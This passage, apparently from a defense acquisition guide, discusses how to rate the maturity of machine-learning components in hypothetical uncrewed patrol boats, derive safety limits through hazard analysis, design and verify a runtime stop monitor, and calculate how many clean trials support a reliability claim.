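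A full assessment suits a major decision. For the time between decisions, GAO describes smaller "knowledge-building" assessments, which help the manager track progress and have no pass mark. The boats will need several of these assessments because experts generally consider a rating good for only one to six months. Even if each rating lasted six months, a five-year prototype would need ten.

### Where the scale misleads for learned software

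The Air Force Research Laboratory report *Technology Maturity Assessment Process Recommendations Version 1.0* (Thompson, Frankford and colleagues, 2022) describes a readiness level as "a snapshot in time" that describes the conditions in which a technology passed its tests. In conversation and on briefing slides, people tend to give the number without the conditions. This omission matters more for a neural network than for a diesel engine, because even a small change in the scene can cause the network to make errors.

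*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that an AI model could reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Its example is a target-recognition system that performs well in clear weather but badly in fog. In principle, the department's definition of a relevant environment already covers this problem, because it requires the full range of intended uses. But nobody can list in advance every condition that affects a network's performance. A test team will think of fog and darkness but may overlook a white hull against a white breakwater.

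Retraining can make a maturity rating out of date. Suppose version 2.3 of the detector earns level 6, and engineers then retrain it on more pictures of rough seas. Version 2.4 finds more vessels among waves but misses gray kayaks at dusk, which version 2.3 found. The trial reports still describe version 2.3, which is no longer on the boats. Any software update can introduce faults, but programmers can often trace which functions an ordinary change affects. Retraining adjusts the whole network and can alter its response to any image. A rating that expires after six months gives little protection if a new version arrives every month.

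Components that are mature individually can also fail together. Thompson and colleagues state that a readiness assessment does not cover integration or the readiness of the whole system. Suppose the boats' detector loses a vessel in low-sun glare for up to three seconds, which its specification allows. Engineers have tested the planner separately, with unbroken position reports. When the two first run together, the planner treats each gap as open water and turns back toward its original course. At top speed the boat covers 30 meters in three seconds, nearly a third of its safety margin, although both components meet their specifications.

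A civil project had the same kind of trouble. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a phone application that sorts recycling. Its developers combined an off-the-shelf vision model with an established tool for generating synthetic images, and many difficulties came from joining parts that other projects had validated separately. A slight decline in the vision model could go unnoticed because the next step relied on input from the user, and an unusual image could then make the whole application fail.

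The department does have integration readiness levels, which rate each link between components from 0 to 9. A system readiness level combines these ratings with the components' own. Rating the link between the detector and the planner would have drawn attention to the lack of testing there, but combining all the ratings into a system level would hide it again.

The department's scale has no separate readiness level for training data or human operators. The software definitions mention representative data at levels 3 and 4, but only as evidence about the software. A claim of level 7 or above needs evidence of performance with users, but nobody has to rate how well those users are prepared. OUSD(R&E) also acknowledges that assessments may leave out reliability, system safety and the fit between people and machines. The detector could therefore reach level 7 when the watch officer supervising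 20 boats has had one afternoon of training.

### Four ways to fill the gaps

Lavin and colleagues propose a separate scale for machine learning, from 0 to 9. Each level has its own review and requirements for data and code. At level 6, developers test the model on data from different sources and on inputs designed to fool it. At level 7, they fix a "golden dataset" for comparing every successive version. At level 8, they can run the model in shadow mode, where it processes live data but controls nothing. The boats' detector could run this way aboard a crewed patrol boat, and engineers could compare its output with what the lookout saw.

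The most useful rule for a program manager is that a deployed system must return to level 7 or earlier when developers alter any of its components. Level 7 on this scale means integration into an existing product, while the department's level 7 means a prototype demonstration in operational conditions. The manager can therefore adopt the rule that a change reopens the rating, but can't carry over the level number.

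Each technology also has a "TRL card", a short record of its data, results, assumptions and known weaknesses. The sample card covers a level 4 tool that helps doctors examine brain tissue. According to the card, the images must come from the same sensors as the training images, and changing the imaging source requires retraining the full model. With an equivalent entry for the boats, the navy would know before buying a cheaper camera that the change would require retraining.

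Lavin and colleagues report using the scale for the brain-tissue tool, factory inspection, the recycling application and particle physics. In the factory project, moving from one site to another noticeably changed the balance between false alarms and missed defects, so the team added a check for this to its automatic tests. These are the developers' own accounts, and they include no comparison with projects that did not use the scale. They show that teams can follow the method but are weak evidence that it prevents failures. None of the projects involved a weapon or a vehicle at sea.

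Browne, an Air Force test pilot and program manager, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, address the missing ratings for data and people. Their AI Readiness Framework has five criteria:

- Alignment: the system's behavior stays within the commander's goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement.
- Justified confidence: test results, including results under stress, support the trust that people place in it.
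- Governance: someone is accountable for the system, tracks its versions, monitors it and can shut it down.
- Data readiness: the training and test data cover the conditions of the mission.
- Human readiness: users have the training and procedures to work with the system and know its limits.

A component must meet each criterion separately, so excellent test scores could not make up for untrained operators. Browne and Bailey accept that a commander with an urgent need might field a system that only partly meets one criterion, if the shortfall is known. Their framework is only a proposal, and they report no trial of it. They also don't set passing thresholds, so two assessors could disagree about how much winter imagery makes a detector ready for winter.

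MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the U.S. government, uses its Transition Maturity Framework to judge whether a technology will find a buyer and users. The framework sets four other scales beside the ordinary readiness level, covering manufacturing, commitment from the program office that would buy the technology, a validated and funded requirement, and acceptance by troops (*TMaF Overview*, 2025). Zides, Youngbull and colleagues wrote the framework for research teams with little experience of acquisition (*Transition Maturity Framework (TMaF)*, 2024).

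Defense Acquisition Magazine traces the framework to the fiscal 2021 defense act, which required a Pentagon energy innovation office to develop and use a tool for tracking technology from research to use. The office built the framework with MITRE, starting in early 2023, and MITRE's overview lists the office's own activities beside several of the levels. The framework therefore has an institutional user, unlike Browne and Bailey's proposal, but this does not show that it leads to safer systems.

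The framework would help the boats' manager prepare the transition plan due at the two-year mark, because it covers whether the next program has agreed to take the boats and committed money. It is less helpful for judging operators. Its scale for troops mostly concerns endorsement, training and adoption, and a unit could endorse the boats yet still fail to notice when a detector misses a kayak. The scale's order is also odd, with adoption across relevant units at level 6, limited operational trials at level 7 and the development of training programs at level 8.

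OUSD(R&E)'s *Defense Technical Risk Assessment Methodology (DTRAM) Criteria Volume* (2023) contains the department's technical risk criteria. Assessors use them to examine eight areas, including technology, software, integration and security, through seven factors such as schedule, resources and evaluation. For example, an assessor asks whether the program has set objective criteria and dates for judging maturity, and whether its test ranges are adequate. The criteria therefore cover much of what a program review needs beyond the ratings of individual parts. But the technology criteria do not mention training data or retraining, so the boats' manager would have to add questions about both.

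These criteria are in official use. According to DAU's *Independent Technical Risk Assessment (ITRA)*, the under secretary's engineers assess one group of the largest programs, and the services or defense agencies assess the others. Middle-tier programs do not need this assessment, but a manager can add one, and the criteria apply to prototypes on any pathway.

| Framework | What it measures | Who has used it |
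|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning readiness levels | Models, data pipelines and code | Civil projects, by their developers' account |
| AI Readiness Framework | Alignment, confidence, governance, data and people | Nobody reported; a proposal |
| Transition Maturity Framework | Technology, manufacturing, buyer, requirement and acceptance by troops | Built with a Pentagon office, which has tied its activities to the levels |
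| Technical risk criteria | Program risk in eight areas | Official assessors of the largest programs |

A small program does not have the staff to run all four. For the boats, the manager could keep the department's levels, add a card for each learned component and reopen its rating after every change. The card can also include two questions from Browne and Bailey about data and operators. The outside reviewer can use the technical risk criteria to check the rest of the program.

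### Rating the boats part by part

The ratings and test details below are invented. "Calm" means waves up to half a meter, and "rough" means waves from half a meter to two meters.

| Component | Calm | Rough | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull and engine | 7 | 7 | The prototype ran the patrol route in both conditions, and the safety crew did no repairs |
| Detector 2.3 | 6 | 5 | Calm: trials on a prototype boat. Rough: recordings from a crewed boat, with a simulated planner |
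| Planner 1.8 | 6 | 6 | It steered the prototype on a range, using positions broadcast by the other vessels |
| Stop monitor 1.2 | 7 | 6 | Calm: it halted the prototype on the patrol route. Rough: it did so only on a range |

A senior official may ask for a single maturity rating for the boat. The average in rough seas is (7 + 5 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 6, the usual threshold for entering full development, even though the component that detects other vessels is only at level 5. The hull's higher rating offsets the detector's lower one in the average, but a good hull cannot make up for a weak detector at sea. Averaging also wrongly treats the gaps between levels as equal.

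Lavin and colleagues rate a system by its lowest-rated part, which is safer and gives the boat a 5. But from the 5 alone, the decision authority cannot tell that the problem is in the detector, that it arises only in rough seas, or that calm-water trials could reasonably continue. The authority also cannot tell whether the detector and the planner work together, because no component rating covers that.

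Whether the detector's split rating becomes a formal 5 or 6 depends on the boats' intended uses, because level 6 requires evidence across the full range of them. If the approved requirement includes rough seas, the formal rating is 5, and the calm-water result counts only as progress toward 6. The manager can report level 6 for a first version if the decision authority has limited that version's operating envelope, the stated conditions in which the boats may act, to calm water. Without this rule, a program could raise any rating by testing only in easy conditions.

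The manager should record the detector's rating with enough detail for a later reviewer to see when it no longer applies:

| Entry | Detector record |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.3, with camera type C and processor type P |
| Rating | Level 6 in calm water; level 5 in rough seas |
| Conditions for both | Daylight, visibility of at least 2 kilometers, speed up to 10 meters per second |
| Not rated | Night, fog, waves over 2 meters, vessels shorter than 4 meters |
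| Evidence for level 6 | Range report 14, March 2027: 240 encounters from a prototype boat with a human at the helm |
| Evidence for level 5 | Laboratory report 9, February 2027: recordings from a crewed boat, run on the boat's processor |
| Known weakness | Loses vessels in low-sun glare for up to three seconds |
| Untested connection | Planner 1.8 has not steered using this detector's reports |
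| Training data | Set 7; 4 percent of the images show rough seas |
| Operators | Six trained watch officers took part in calm water, none in rough seas |
| Raters and dissent | Independent team of four; one member preferred level 5 throughout because all the test vessels came from one harbor |
| Expires | June 30, 2027, or on any change to the network, camera, processor or link to the planner |

Whether the 240 recorded encounters are enough depends on the reliability the navy wants to claim. The shortage of rough-sea images probably explains some of the lower rating, and engineers can use it to decide what to collect next. Because the connection between the detector and the planner is untested, the planner should not steer by the detector without a safety crew, even in calm water, where both are rated level 6. The recorded dissent justifies a few days of trials in a second harbor.

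If the engineers release version 2.4, it starts without a rating. The team can rerun the old recordings within hours and repeat some of the range trials, so the new version does not have to start again from level 1. But the manager should not carry over the earlier version's rating of 6 until the team has reviewed those results.

### Is a simple common scale worth keeping?

Some managers will object, with good reason, that decision makers understand a scale from 1 to 9 and have no time for a twelve-line record of every component. GAO's *Appendix VIII*, a summary of the levels, describes them as common across government agencies, and GAO links technologies that were less mature than recommended to delays and cost increases. An official can quickly recognize that danger from a familiar number. With five new scales, each with its own vocabulary, the official might have to rely on whoever gives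 the briefing.

However, organizations do not all use the scale in the same way. Some adapt the definitions to their own products, and GAO has found that programs can easily interpret "relevant environment" and "operational environment" differently. Two managers can both report level 6 when one has tested in a harbor on a clear morning and the other in a crowded strait in winter. Optimism makes this worse, particularly before a contract award, when contractors want funding.

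The manager can keep the number and add the software version, the sea conditions and the expiry date. The decision authority would see: "Detector 2.3: level 6 in calm water, level 5 in rough seas, valid to June 30." The outside reviewer would get the full record. Keeping that record current will take some staff time with every software release, so the manager should budget for the work from the start. If a reporting form has space for only one digit, the manager should enter the lowest component rating for the conditions in which the boats are meant to operate, which is 5 when the requirement includes rough seas.

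## Setting safety limits and showing that they hold

A maturity rating records the conditions in which a component has worked, but not what the boats must never do. If the contract requires only that they "operate safely", two reviewers can watch the same trial and disagree about the result. A rule that the boats must keep 100 meters from other vessels is much better because a tester can measure it, but the boats cannot always obey it. A speedboat can come within 100 meters of a patrol boat that is lying still, and no software on the patrol boat can prevent that. The manager needs limits that the boats can obey, and evidence that they obey them wherever the navy intends to use the boats.

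### From losses to a limit

Engineers find such limits through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. With older methods, they mostly look for parts that break. But accidents also happen when every part meets its specification, as when the planner turned back toward its course during a gap that the detector's specification allowed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, covers both cases because it treats an accident as a failure of control. It also works without a long accident record, which is why *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) ranks it among the most promising methods for autonomous ships.

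The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps. The analysts first list the losses that the people concerned would find unacceptable. For the boats, these are death or injury, damage to any vessel and a failed patrol. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. The handbook's first example is an aircraft that violates minimum separation, and the boats' equivalent is "a patrol boat comes too close to another vessel". "The camera fails" does not belong on the list because it is one possible cause of a hazard, and listing it this early would draw attention away from other causes. The analysts also avoid the word "unsafe", since the list is supposed to define it. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that a patrol boat must not come too close to another vessel.

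In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information is sent back. A watch officer assigns routes to the boats. Each boat's planner commands the engine and rudder, and the stop monitor can overrule the planner and order full braking. The detector reports other vessels to the planner, and the boat sends its status to the officer. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a "process model", its current picture of the situation. Many unsafe commands result from errors in that picture. For example, if the detector loses track of a kayak, the planner's process model shows open water where the kayak is.

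The third step takes each command in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could cause a hazard. For the stop command, the results might be:

| How the command goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | A vessel closes from ahead and the boat keeps its speed |
| Given where it does harm | The boat stops in a narrow channel with a ferry close behind |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts when the boat can no longer stop in time |
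| Ended too soon or applied too long | The boat moves off before the other vessel has passed |

In the fourth step, analysts look for causes. Braking could start late because of glare, an overloaded processor or an officer who has switched the monitor off. Each cause leads to a design change, a requirement or a test. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by trial and error, counts writing safety requirements as a fifth step.

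For the boats, the analysis could produce this limit: "While a boat is moving, no other vessel may be within 100 meters of it." A boat can meet this limit by stopping in time, whatever the other vessel does afterward. The handbook also allows constraints that apply once a hazard has occurred, so the analysts should add a second constraint. If a vessel comes within 100 meters of a stopped boat, the boat must sound a signal and alert the watch officer.

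The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarizes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes when a team applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) before the flight test. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. For example, it was sometimes unclear whether the human or the autonomy was in control, and the maneuver for handing control back to a human was possibly unsafe. The case suggests that standard processes can miss many safety issues in such a system. It does not show how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident, or whether a second team would have found the same ones. The guidebook warns that the quality of STPA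 results varies widely with the team's expertise and that the method does not produce probabilities.

Analysts can also do this work before anyone has built the system. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly a jet into formation beside a crewed aircraft. It identifies six hazards and 14 "common cause scenarios", conditions that could each lead to one or more of the hazards. Losing GPS, for example, could cause the jet to fly too close to another aircraft, leave its permitted airspace or depart from the planned operation. The boats' manager should have the first analysis done before the design is fixed, when adding a second navigation source means adding a line to a specification rather than refitting 20 boats.

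### The monitor and its fallback

It is very hard to show by testing alone that a learned controller will always respect a limit. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that traditional verification could take hundreds of billions of hours of tests. Runtime assurance reduces the problem by adding a simpler component that engineers can check thoroughly. It has four parts:

- The complex controller does the work. On the boats, this is the planner, acting on the detector's reports.
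- The monitor compares the boat's situation with the limit several times a second.
- The switching rule sets the point at which the monitor takes over.
- The fallback is the action that follows, which for the boats is full braking.

The Department of Defense's guidebook calls the arrangement a deterministic "wrapper", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response. Engineers can replace the planner without redesigning the monitor, as long as the connection between them does not change.

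Designers can choose how the monitor intervenes. The 2021 tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* distinguishes switching, where the backup controller takes over completely, from filtering, where the system gradually adjusts the main controller's commands. Hobbs and colleagues add latching, where the backup controller stays in control until some condition is met. A filter disturbs the mission less, but a latched stop is easier to test because the boat is either under the planner's control or braking. A latched stop also suits a first version whose crews are still learning what to expect.

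These designs work only if, from every state in which the monitor has not yet intervened, the fallback can still keep the system safe.

A monitor that only checks whether the nearest vessel is more than 100 meters away fails this condition, because at 101 meters it would report no problem although a boat at full speed could no longer stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a jet that is exactly at the minimum distance from its leader but closing too fast to avoid a collision. The monitor therefore has to predict what would happen if the fallback started now.

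Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, express this prediction as a number. Let h be the distance to the limit, positive on the safe side. The monitor simulates the fallback for T seconds and records the lowest value of h along the way. It also checks whether the simulation ends in a "backup safe set", a group of states in which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. The smaller of the two results is the remaining margin:

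margin = min(lowest h during the fallback, h_b at its end)

Here, h_b is positive or zero inside the backup safe set. The monitor must intervene before the margin falls below zero. For the patrol boats, the backup safe set is "stopped". Being stopped counts as safe only because the limit applies to a moving boat. If the rule were "no vessel within 100 meters, ever", a stopped boat could still break it, and the fallback would have no safe state to reach.

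Singletary and colleagues use a filter that blends the planner's command with a fallback command. The fallback's share is e^(−β × margin), where β sets how sharply the filter responds. If β were 0.05 per meter, a boat with 100 meters of margin would follow the planner almost entirely. With 20 meters left, the fallback would make up 37 percent of the command, and with no margin left, all of it.

### How far away must the boat detect a vessel?

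The switching rule for the boats follows from a calculation. Suppose a boat travels at 10 meters per second and another vessel approaches head-on at the same speed. Processing, checking and engine response take 2 seconds in total, and the boat then slows by 1 meter per second every second.

1. During the delay, the boat covers 10 × 2 = 20 meters.
2. While braking, it covers 10² / (2 × 1) = 50 meters in 10 seconds. It therefore stops after 70 meters and 12 seconds.
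3. The other vessel covers 10 × 12 = 120 meters in that time.
4. The required separation adds 100 meters, and the possible error in the measured positions adds 20.

The detector must therefore report the vessel at 70 + 120 + 100 + 20 = 310 meters or more. With v for the boat's speed, u for the other vessel's speed, d for the delay and a for the braking rate, the general formula is:

range = vd + v²/(2a) + u(d + v/a) + separation + position error

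Suppose trials show that the detector is effective up to 400 meters in calm water and 250 meters in rough seas, leaving aside for now how many encounters are needed to support these figures.

| Conditions | Boat's speed | Range needed | Detector's range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 m/s | 310 m | 400 m | Passes with 90 m to spare |
| Rough | 10 m/s | 310 m | 250 m | Fails by 60 m |
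| Rough | 5 m/s | 212.5 m | 250 m | Passes with 37.5 m to spare |

At 5 meters per second, the boat needs only 22.5 meters and 7 seconds to stop, and the other vessel covers 70 meters in that time. Slowing down helps mainly because it gives the other vessel less time to approach. The navy can still operate the boats in rough seas, but it has to approve a lower speed for those conditions.

If one of the detector's three-second gaps in low-sun glare begins just as a vessel comes into range, the delay grows from 2 seconds to 5. The calm-water requirement then rises to 370 meters, which the detector still meets. In rough seas at 5 meters per second, the requirement rises to 257.5 meters, and the detector falls short by 7.5 meters. The rough-sea speed limit should therefore be 4.5 meters per second, or the boats should stay out of rough water when the sun is low.

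These results define the operating envelope. Each condition needs a limit, a way of measuring it and a response when the boat reaches it:

| Condition | Calm water | Rough seas | How the boat or crew can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | Up to 0.5 m | 0.5 to 2 m | Motion sensor on the boat |
| Boat's speed | Up to 10 m/s | Up to 4.5 m/s | Satellite navigation |
| Other vessels' speed | Up to 10 m/s | Up to 10 m/s | Choice of patrol area; radar |
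| Light and visibility | Daylight, at least 2 km | Daylight, at least 2 km | Clock and weather reports; watch officer |

The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026 by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, defines terms that the manager could use instead of inventing new ones. A ship enters a "fallback state" when it cannot stay within its operational envelope. It is in an "unsafe state" if it has left the envelope without reaching a fallback state and the problem could directly cause an accident. A patrol boat still running at 10 meters per second after the waves have passed half a meter would be a clear example of an unsafe state. To avoid this, the software should reduce speed when waves reach, say, 0.4 meters, before the detector's range drops. The code is voluntary and excludes warships and other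 government vessels on non-commercial service, so it does not bind the navy.

### What a proof can establish

A trial covers only the encounters that the testers arrange. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds in every state of a model, including states that nobody thought to test. A modern neural network is usually too large and complex for a useful proof about its behavior at sea. The stop monitor is a good candidate for formal verification because it consists of only a few equations and a rule.

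*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies the method to a similar problem, with machine-checked proofs that a robot moving in two dimensions avoids moving obstacles even when its sensors and motors are somewhat inaccurate. The result holds "as long as the robot fits to the model". Some earlier work had verified a program against its specification but had not verified the robot's motion. The boats need both a proof that the braking rule keeps a boat within its limit and a proof that the monitor's code follows the rule.

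The first proof for the boats would show that no boat will be moving when another vessel is within 100 meters, provided that the delay is at most 2 seconds, braking is at least 1 meter per second squared, position error is at most 20 meters, other vessels travel at no more than 10 meters per second, and the detector reports each one at 310 meters or more. These conditions are assumptions about sensors, physics or other people. Mathematics cannot confirm them, so each needs its own evidence.

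| Assumption | Evidence to collect | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Braking of at least 1 m/s² | Stopping trials with full fuel, and with waves from behind | A fouled propeller; at 0.8 m/s², the boat needs 347.5 m |
| Delay of 2 s or less | Timing with the processor under full load | A software update; glare |
| Other vessels at 10 m/s or less | Traffic records for the patrol area | A speedboat at 20 m/s; the boat then needs 430 m |
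| Position error of 20 m or less | Comparison with accurately tracked test vessels | Satellite jamming |
| Vessels reported in time | Encounter trials in each condition | Spray, darkness, very small craft |

The reviewer should also check combinations of problems. In calm water, the 400-meter detector is adequate with either three seconds of glare or a fouled propeller. If both happen together, the boat needs 407.5 meters, so the guarantee no longer holds.

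Some quantities have no firm upper or lower bound. In flight testing, an aircraft's properties may be uncertain during the maneuver meant to measure them. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) proposes a monitor that uses simulated flights to estimate statistically whether the aircraft will soon become unsafe. Braking in rough seas may need a similar monitor, since a wave can push a boat forward as it slows. If the program uses one, the manager should tell the decision authority that the monitor's guarantee is probabilistic.

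### Flight tests and simulations

The most relevant full-scale test used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the U.S. Air Force flies for experiments. Singletary and colleagues tested their filter on it in September 2024, while a human pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. The aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, remain on one side of a virtual fence and keep the load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g. Five flights completed all 14 test points, and the jet never crossed the altitude limits or the fence.

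The load briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The engineers had limited the commanded load, assuming the aircraft would respond in a simple way, but the real aircraft overshot. With the same kind of error, a boat would travel a few extra meters after braking, so the stopping trials should measure the boat's actual movement and not the command sent to the engine. The filter also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, and the jet bounced gently up and down while the pilot pushed against it.

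These flights show that the method can work on a fast vehicle, even when deliberately provoked, but fourteen test points are far too few to estimate how often it would fail. The fence was also stationary, and the team lists avoiding other aircraft as future work. Singletary runs a company that sells this kind of safety software, so the navy has a further reason to repeat the tests on its own boats.

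The X-62A has also flown under the control of machine-learning software. Edwards Air Force Base reports that its safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time but never had to use the safety switch. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how safe the AI is by itself. According to The Air Current, the conditions were tightly constrained, and the aircraft's long-established "safety trips" monitored more than 200 limits.

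*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) compares a learned ship controller with and without a verified filter in simulation. The controller steers a 175-meter container ship through encounters with one other vessel. The filter allows only actions that comply with a formal version of the collision rules.

| Controller | Collisions | Reached the goal |
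|---|---|---|
| Trained with a reward for following the rules, no filter | 2.85% | 90.7% |
| Same controller, filter added after training | 0% | 47.6% |
| Trained with the filter | 0% | 86.3% |

The table covers encounters that the researchers designed to be critical. In 49 encounters taken from real traffic off the U.S. coast, adding the filter after training reduced success much less, from 84.7 to 82.4 percent. The boats' contractor should therefore develop the planner with the stop monitor active from the start, and the manager should ask for results from both ordinary and difficult traffic. The zero in the collision column depends on the assumption that the ship knows the other vessel's position without error, but the patrol boats will not have error-free positions.

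*Aero-VPA* (2026) reports mixed results for a learned drone controller with a safety shield. Without the shield, the drone succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts at one mission and in 6 of 36 when the team repeated the test. With the shield, it succeeded in 20 and then 19. The shield roughly tripled the success rate, but close to half the attempts still failed. Across all the shielded missions, the shield intervened an average of six to seven times per mission. A controller that needs this much correction is not ready, even if the shield catches most of its mistakes, so the decision authority should see the number of interventions alongside the number of violations.

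### When the monitor does not help

Suppose the boats' stop monitor is separate software but gets other vessels' positions from the detector. If the detector misses a gray kayak at dusk, the planner steers toward it and the monitor doesn't stop the boat. Both then fail, however carefully engineers have verified the monitor. Giving the monitor its own radar would help, provided the radar also has the range that the calculation requires. Radar can miss a wooden kayak that a camera would find, so the safest arrangement is to stop when either sensor reports a vessel, although this causes more false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues protect their jet with one monitor for collisions and airspace, another for the aircraft's own flight limits, and a human safety pilot, for whom the uncrewed boats have no equivalent.

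A monitor that mistakes wave crests for vessels will stop the boats needlessly. If this happened to each boat once an hour, the officer supervising all 20 would have to deal with a stop every three minutes on average. Sooner or later, someone would switch the monitor off to get through the watch. In aviation, operational trials with ordinary airline pilots check whether alerts are acceptable in daily use, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). The trial of TCAS, the collision-warning system on commercial aircraft, led to several changes, including a higher altitude limit for alerts near the ground.

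The boats' team can measure the problem before the monitor controls anything. In a 2015 Air Force test described by Hobbs and colleagues, a collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, while a safety pilot remained responsible. NASA's small-drone tests also started by checking how the onboard systems assessed risk and only later let them command maneuvers (Ancel, 2024). The patrol boats could spend their first weeks the same way, with a safety crew aboard. The manager could set a ceiling, such as one needless stop per boat in 50 hours, and require the boats to record each time someone disables the monitor.

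**A fallback can make things worse.** Braking works well when another vessel approaches from ahead, but poorly when a ferry comes up from behind, because a boat that kept its speed might have stayed clear. The 2016 work on ground robots describes the same problem with robots that stop where an obstacle cannot avoid them, and adds a stricter standard, "passive friendly safety", to rule this out. By that standard, 100 meters may be too little. A ferry at 10 meters per second that takes 5 seconds to react and slows by 0.5 meters per second squared needs 150 meters to stop. A boat without power can also drift onto rocks.

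The container-ship simulation has three emergency maneuvers: turning away, steering behind the other vessel and speeding up. The patrol boats could use a similar set, but engineers would have to verify each maneuver and the rule for choosing among them. For a first version, it is simpler to exclude narrow channels, where stopping is most dangerous, from the envelope.

A monitor can check distance, speed, position and time, but not whether the people in an approaching boat are civilians, because no simple measurement distinguishes a fishing crew from an armed one. Recognizing civilians would take another learned component, with the same weaknesses as the first. Even ordinary navigation rules can be hard to formalize. In the ship simulation, the researchers could not write a formal version of the duty to minimize the risk of collision, so their proof does not cover whether the emergency maneuvers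 do so.

The manager can sometimes replace such limits with rules that a machine can check, such as the armed boats' marked firing area and operator confirmation. These rules are easy to test, and they restrict where and when a mistake can happen, but the operator can still confirm the wrong target. Only trials with real operators can show whether people can tell a fishing boat from an attacker on the boat's video, in poor light and with 19 other boats to watch.

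## How much testing a reliability claim needs

The proof for the stop monitor assumes that the detector reports every vessel in time, and trials are the main way to find out how often it does. Sea trials are slow and expensive, so a contractor may come to a review with 30 successful trials and describe the boats as reliable. The decision authority can use a short formula to work out how strong a claim those 30 trials support. The formula holds only under certain conditions, which a test team can easily break.

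The team must first agree on what to count. For the boats, an "encounter" could be any occasion when another vessel would come within 100 meters if the patrol boat held its course and speed. A "breach" is an encounter in which the boat is still moving when the other vessel gets that close. If the team also counted ships that would have passed a kilometer away, it would collect hundreds of easy successes. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) used a similar measure for simulated encounters among uncrewed boats. It took the shortest distance between two vessels during each encounter and counted less than 10 meters as a near miss and less than 3 meters as a collision. The patrol boats' testers should record the distance too, because a boat that stops 101 meters from the other vessel passes just as one that stops 300 meters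 away does, but is much closer to failing.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

A boat's reliability, R, is the chance that it gets through one encounter without a breach. If every encounter carries the same risk and none affects another, the chance of n clean encounters is R^n. A boat with 95 percent reliability, which would breach the limit once in 20 encounters on average, still has a 21 percent chance of completing 30 without a breach. Thirty clean trials are therefore weak evidence that a boat's reliability is above 95 percent.

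A useful test is long enough that an inadequate boat would rarely pass. If C is the confidence the decision authority wants, R^n must be no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

For 99 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, this is ln(0.10) / ln(0.99) = 229.1, so the boats need 230 clean encounters.

| Reliability claimed | Clean encounters at 90% confidence | Clean encounters at 95% confidence |
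|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

A manager can check such figures in software. The Python library reliability, for example, also gives 2,995 for the last case.

A 90 percent confidence level means that a boat with less than 99 percent reliability has less than a 10 percent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a boat that passes has a 90 percent chance of being reliable enough. The choice of level also greatly changes how much testing is needed. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent confidence for vehicle components. At that level, a contractor could claim 99 percent reliability after only 69 clean encounters, so a manager should not accept a reliability figure without its confidence level.

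Solved for reliability, the same formula is R = (1 − C)^(1/n). Thirty sea trials without a failure support a claim of about 92.6 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence. The detector's record lists 240 calm-water encounters. If the detector reported every vessel in time, those encounters support a claim of just over 99 percent reliability for it at the same confidence. But a human was steering, so they are no evidence that the planner would have kept its distance.

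### What 99 percent means for 20 boats

If all 20 boats are at sea and each has 10 encounters a day, the fleet has 200 encounters a day. At 99 percent reliability, the navy should expect two breaches a day, and only about one day in seven would pass without any. If the true reliability were 92.6 percent, the lowest figure supported by 30 trials without a breach, the navy should expect about 15 breaches a day.

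Most breaches would not end in a collision, so the navy might accept one across the fleet every five days, which means completing 99.9 percent of encounters without a breach. A single test boat that completed 10 staged encounters a day would need 300 days at sea without a breach to show this at 95 percent confidence. If the navy wanted no more than one breach a year across the fleet, the boat would need about 168,000 clean encounters at 90 percent confidence, or 46 years of testing.

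Kalra and Paddock found the same difficulty with self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95 percent confidence that autonomous cars are no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate that the cars are safe with respect to deaths and injuries, though a few million failure-free miles could support a claim about more frequent events such as crashes. The boats' live trials should likewise measure breaches, which are common enough to count, and any claim about collisions needs other evidence.

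### Allowing for a failure

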